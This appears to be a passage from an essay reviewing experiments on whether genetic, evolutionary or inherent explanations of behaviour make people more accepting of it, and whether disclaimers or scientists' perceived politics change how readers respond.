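Ibrahim Ismail's master's thesis, *Effects of genetic and experiential explanations for killing on subsequent bug-killing behaviour*, describes an experiment of this kind in more detail. University students read a genetic explanation, an explanation based on experience, or a neutral passage. They then worked at their own pace with a device that they believed was killing bugs, although no bugs died. Half of them had already "killed" one bug at the researchers' request. Students who read the genetic explanation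 were more accepting of killing than those who read the experiential one, mainly among those who had already "killed" a bug. These students may have welcomed the genetic explanation because it relieved their guilt, as Ismail had suggested in advance. If so, readers who have something to excuse may be the most likely to infer that what is genetic is acceptable.

The main comparison in both reports is between genetic and experiential explanations, so it is hard to say which of them changed people's minds. In the Canadian experiments, men who had read about evolution were more lenient than men who had read about society. Comparison with a control group suggested that the social article had made its readers less lenient, not that the evolutionary article had made its readers more lenient. Similarly, reading that people learn to kill bugs may have made killing them seem less acceptable than before.

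In the second study by Ismail and colleagues, men and women read either a genetic or an experiential explanation of why men are more promiscuous than women. Men who read the genetic explanation reported less interest in long-term commitment than the other men, and less than women who read either explanation. The article's title says that genetic explanations increase the acceptability of male promiscuity, but interest in commitment is not a moral judgement. A man might take the explanation as information about what he is likely to enjoy and still think that promiscuity is wrong. The result still matters because an explanation that changes what men want could do harm without persuading anyone that the behaviour is right.

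### Why "is" suggests "ought"

Tworek and Cimpian (2016) studied how people move from "is" to "ought" in everyday matters. They began with what they call an inherence bias, a preference for explaining things by their own features when asked on the spot. For example, when asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most of us think first of the roses' beauty. The real reason has more to do with the flower trade, which needed a flower it could import in bulk in February. If beauty is the explanation, roses seem the obvious choice and it is easy to conclude that people ought to give them, whereas a commercial accident makes it easier to see that people could have given something else.

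In the first study, 122 American adults read facts about common habits, such as that 94 per cent of Americans eat pizza, and said whether things should be that way. People with a stronger inherence bias approved more of the habits. The correlation was 0.30, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for education, reasoning ability, politics and belief in a just world. In the second study, with 112 adults, the bias predicted approval of common behaviour but not of uncommon behaviour, so people with the bias were not simply approving of everything. The link with approval of common behaviour appeared again in a preregistered replication with 168 adults. Among 80 children aged four to seven, the correlation between the bias and approval was 0.45.

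Two further studies tested whether the explanations cause the approval. In one, about half of 267 adults first filled in a questionnaire that promoted historical explanations, for instance that paper is rectangular only by accident of history. That half's approval of common habits averaged 5.45 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.78 for the others, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. In the other study, 48 children heard reasons for familiar customs. Some reasons were based on a feature of the thing, such as brides wearing white because white is bright, and others were historical, such as brides wearing white because an important queen did and everyone copied her. The children approved less of the customs with historical explanations (0.66 compared with 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations).

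These effects are modest. Tworek and Cimpian did not find the pattern they expected in another study, where the common and uncommon behaviours were closer in frequency. They also acknowledge that the questionnaire worked partly by making adults distrust their first thoughts, so some of its effect may have come from general caution. And someone who says it is good that so many people eat pizza may not be making a moral judgement.

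None of the studies was about evolution, but they suggest that the wording of an evolutionary explanation could affect readers' moral judgements, which writers on evolution could test. "Men are promiscuous by nature" explains a behaviour by an inner feature of men. "Under certain conditions in the past, men with more partners left more children" explains it by history, and leads readers to ask what would have happened under other conditions. If Tworek and Cimpian are right, the second version should make readers less inclined to approve of the behaviour. Dar-Nimrod and colleagues similarly suggest that evolutionary and social explanations might have the same effect on blame if readers learned how much the influence of genes depends on circumstances.

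*Deontic introduction* (2015) gives a different account of the step from "is" to "ought", based on goals. According to the paper, people who learn that children are hungry in Somalia easily infer that they ought to give to famine relief. They see that an action would help achieve a goal they value, so they come to value the action too. In effect, readers supply their own bridge premise. The evolutionary article that the Canadian students read described passing on one's genes as "the ultimate evolutionary goal", a loaded phrase, because natural selection has no goals. Readers who valued having as many descendants as possible might have transferred some of that value to the means. Most of the students probably did not value this, which may be another reason why the article had no clear effect.

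### Whether disclaimers and scientific authority matter

These experiments compared different explanations, not the same explanation with and without a disclaimer, so they can't show whether telling readers that "natural" does not mean "good" affects their moral judgements.

The philosopher Ivar Hannikainen studied a related question in *Inferences about moral values in scientific research*. Participants read about scientists who reported evidence on how far intelligence is inherited, and inferred the scientists' moral views and motives from that evidence, whatever aims the scientists had stated. Two preregistered replications found the same for other contentious topics. A disclaimer may therefore fail to convince readers that the writer is neutral. It could still serve its main purpose of keeping readers from excusing rape, because a reader who thinks Thornhill and Palmer secretly excuse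 it might condemn it all the more.

Scientific American's *The Danger of Judging Scientists by What They Discover* warns that scientists may hesitate to publish controversial findings if they expect the public to judge their character by their data. It also reports evidence that scientists' values can influence which hypotheses they test and how they test them. It is therefore reasonable for readers to wonder about a scientist's values, but a single finding is poor evidence of those values, because a researcher who hoped to find no difference between the sexes may still find one and report it.

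The Canadian results suggest that scientific authority alone does not change readers' moral judgements, because the men found both explanations about equally scientific but only the social one changed their judgements. Readers also differ in how much authority they grant scientists. Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte (2024), in *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists*, found that people across the political spectrum hold stereotypes about scientists' politics, for example that they are liberal, and that these stereotypes affect how people's own politics relate to their trust in scientists. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), which included 7,800 Americans, found that the strength of the link between politics and trust varies by scientific occupation. An evolutionary psychologist's disclaimer may therefore reassure some readers more than others, depending partly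 on what they assume about evolutionary psychologists' politics.

### The politics of evolutionary psychologists

Critics of sociobiology and evolutionary psychology have often suspected researchers in these fields of having a conservative political agenda. Joshua Tybur, Geoffrey Miller and Steven Gangestad tested this in 2007 with an online survey of 168 psychology doctoral students in the United States. Thirty-one identified as adaptationists, meaning they explained behaviour mainly by evolved adaptations. These students were much less conservative than the typical American, and no more conservative than the other 137 students.

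This is evidence against the idea that people take up evolutionary psychology to defend right-wing politics. It also suggests that readers who infer a scientist's politics from a hypothesis about sex differences will often be wrong. But 31 students are a small sample, and they may differ from the established researchers who write popular books.

The survey cannot show whether evolutionary psychologists' arguments contain hidden values. A left-wing biologist can call dominant males "superior" without noticing that the word has two senses, and a conservative can describe the same animals in neutral terms. Many of the values that enter scientific descriptions are shared by people of different political opinions, as was the expectation that led biologists to call females "coy". If both groups of students shared an assumption of that kind, comparing their politics would not have revealed it.
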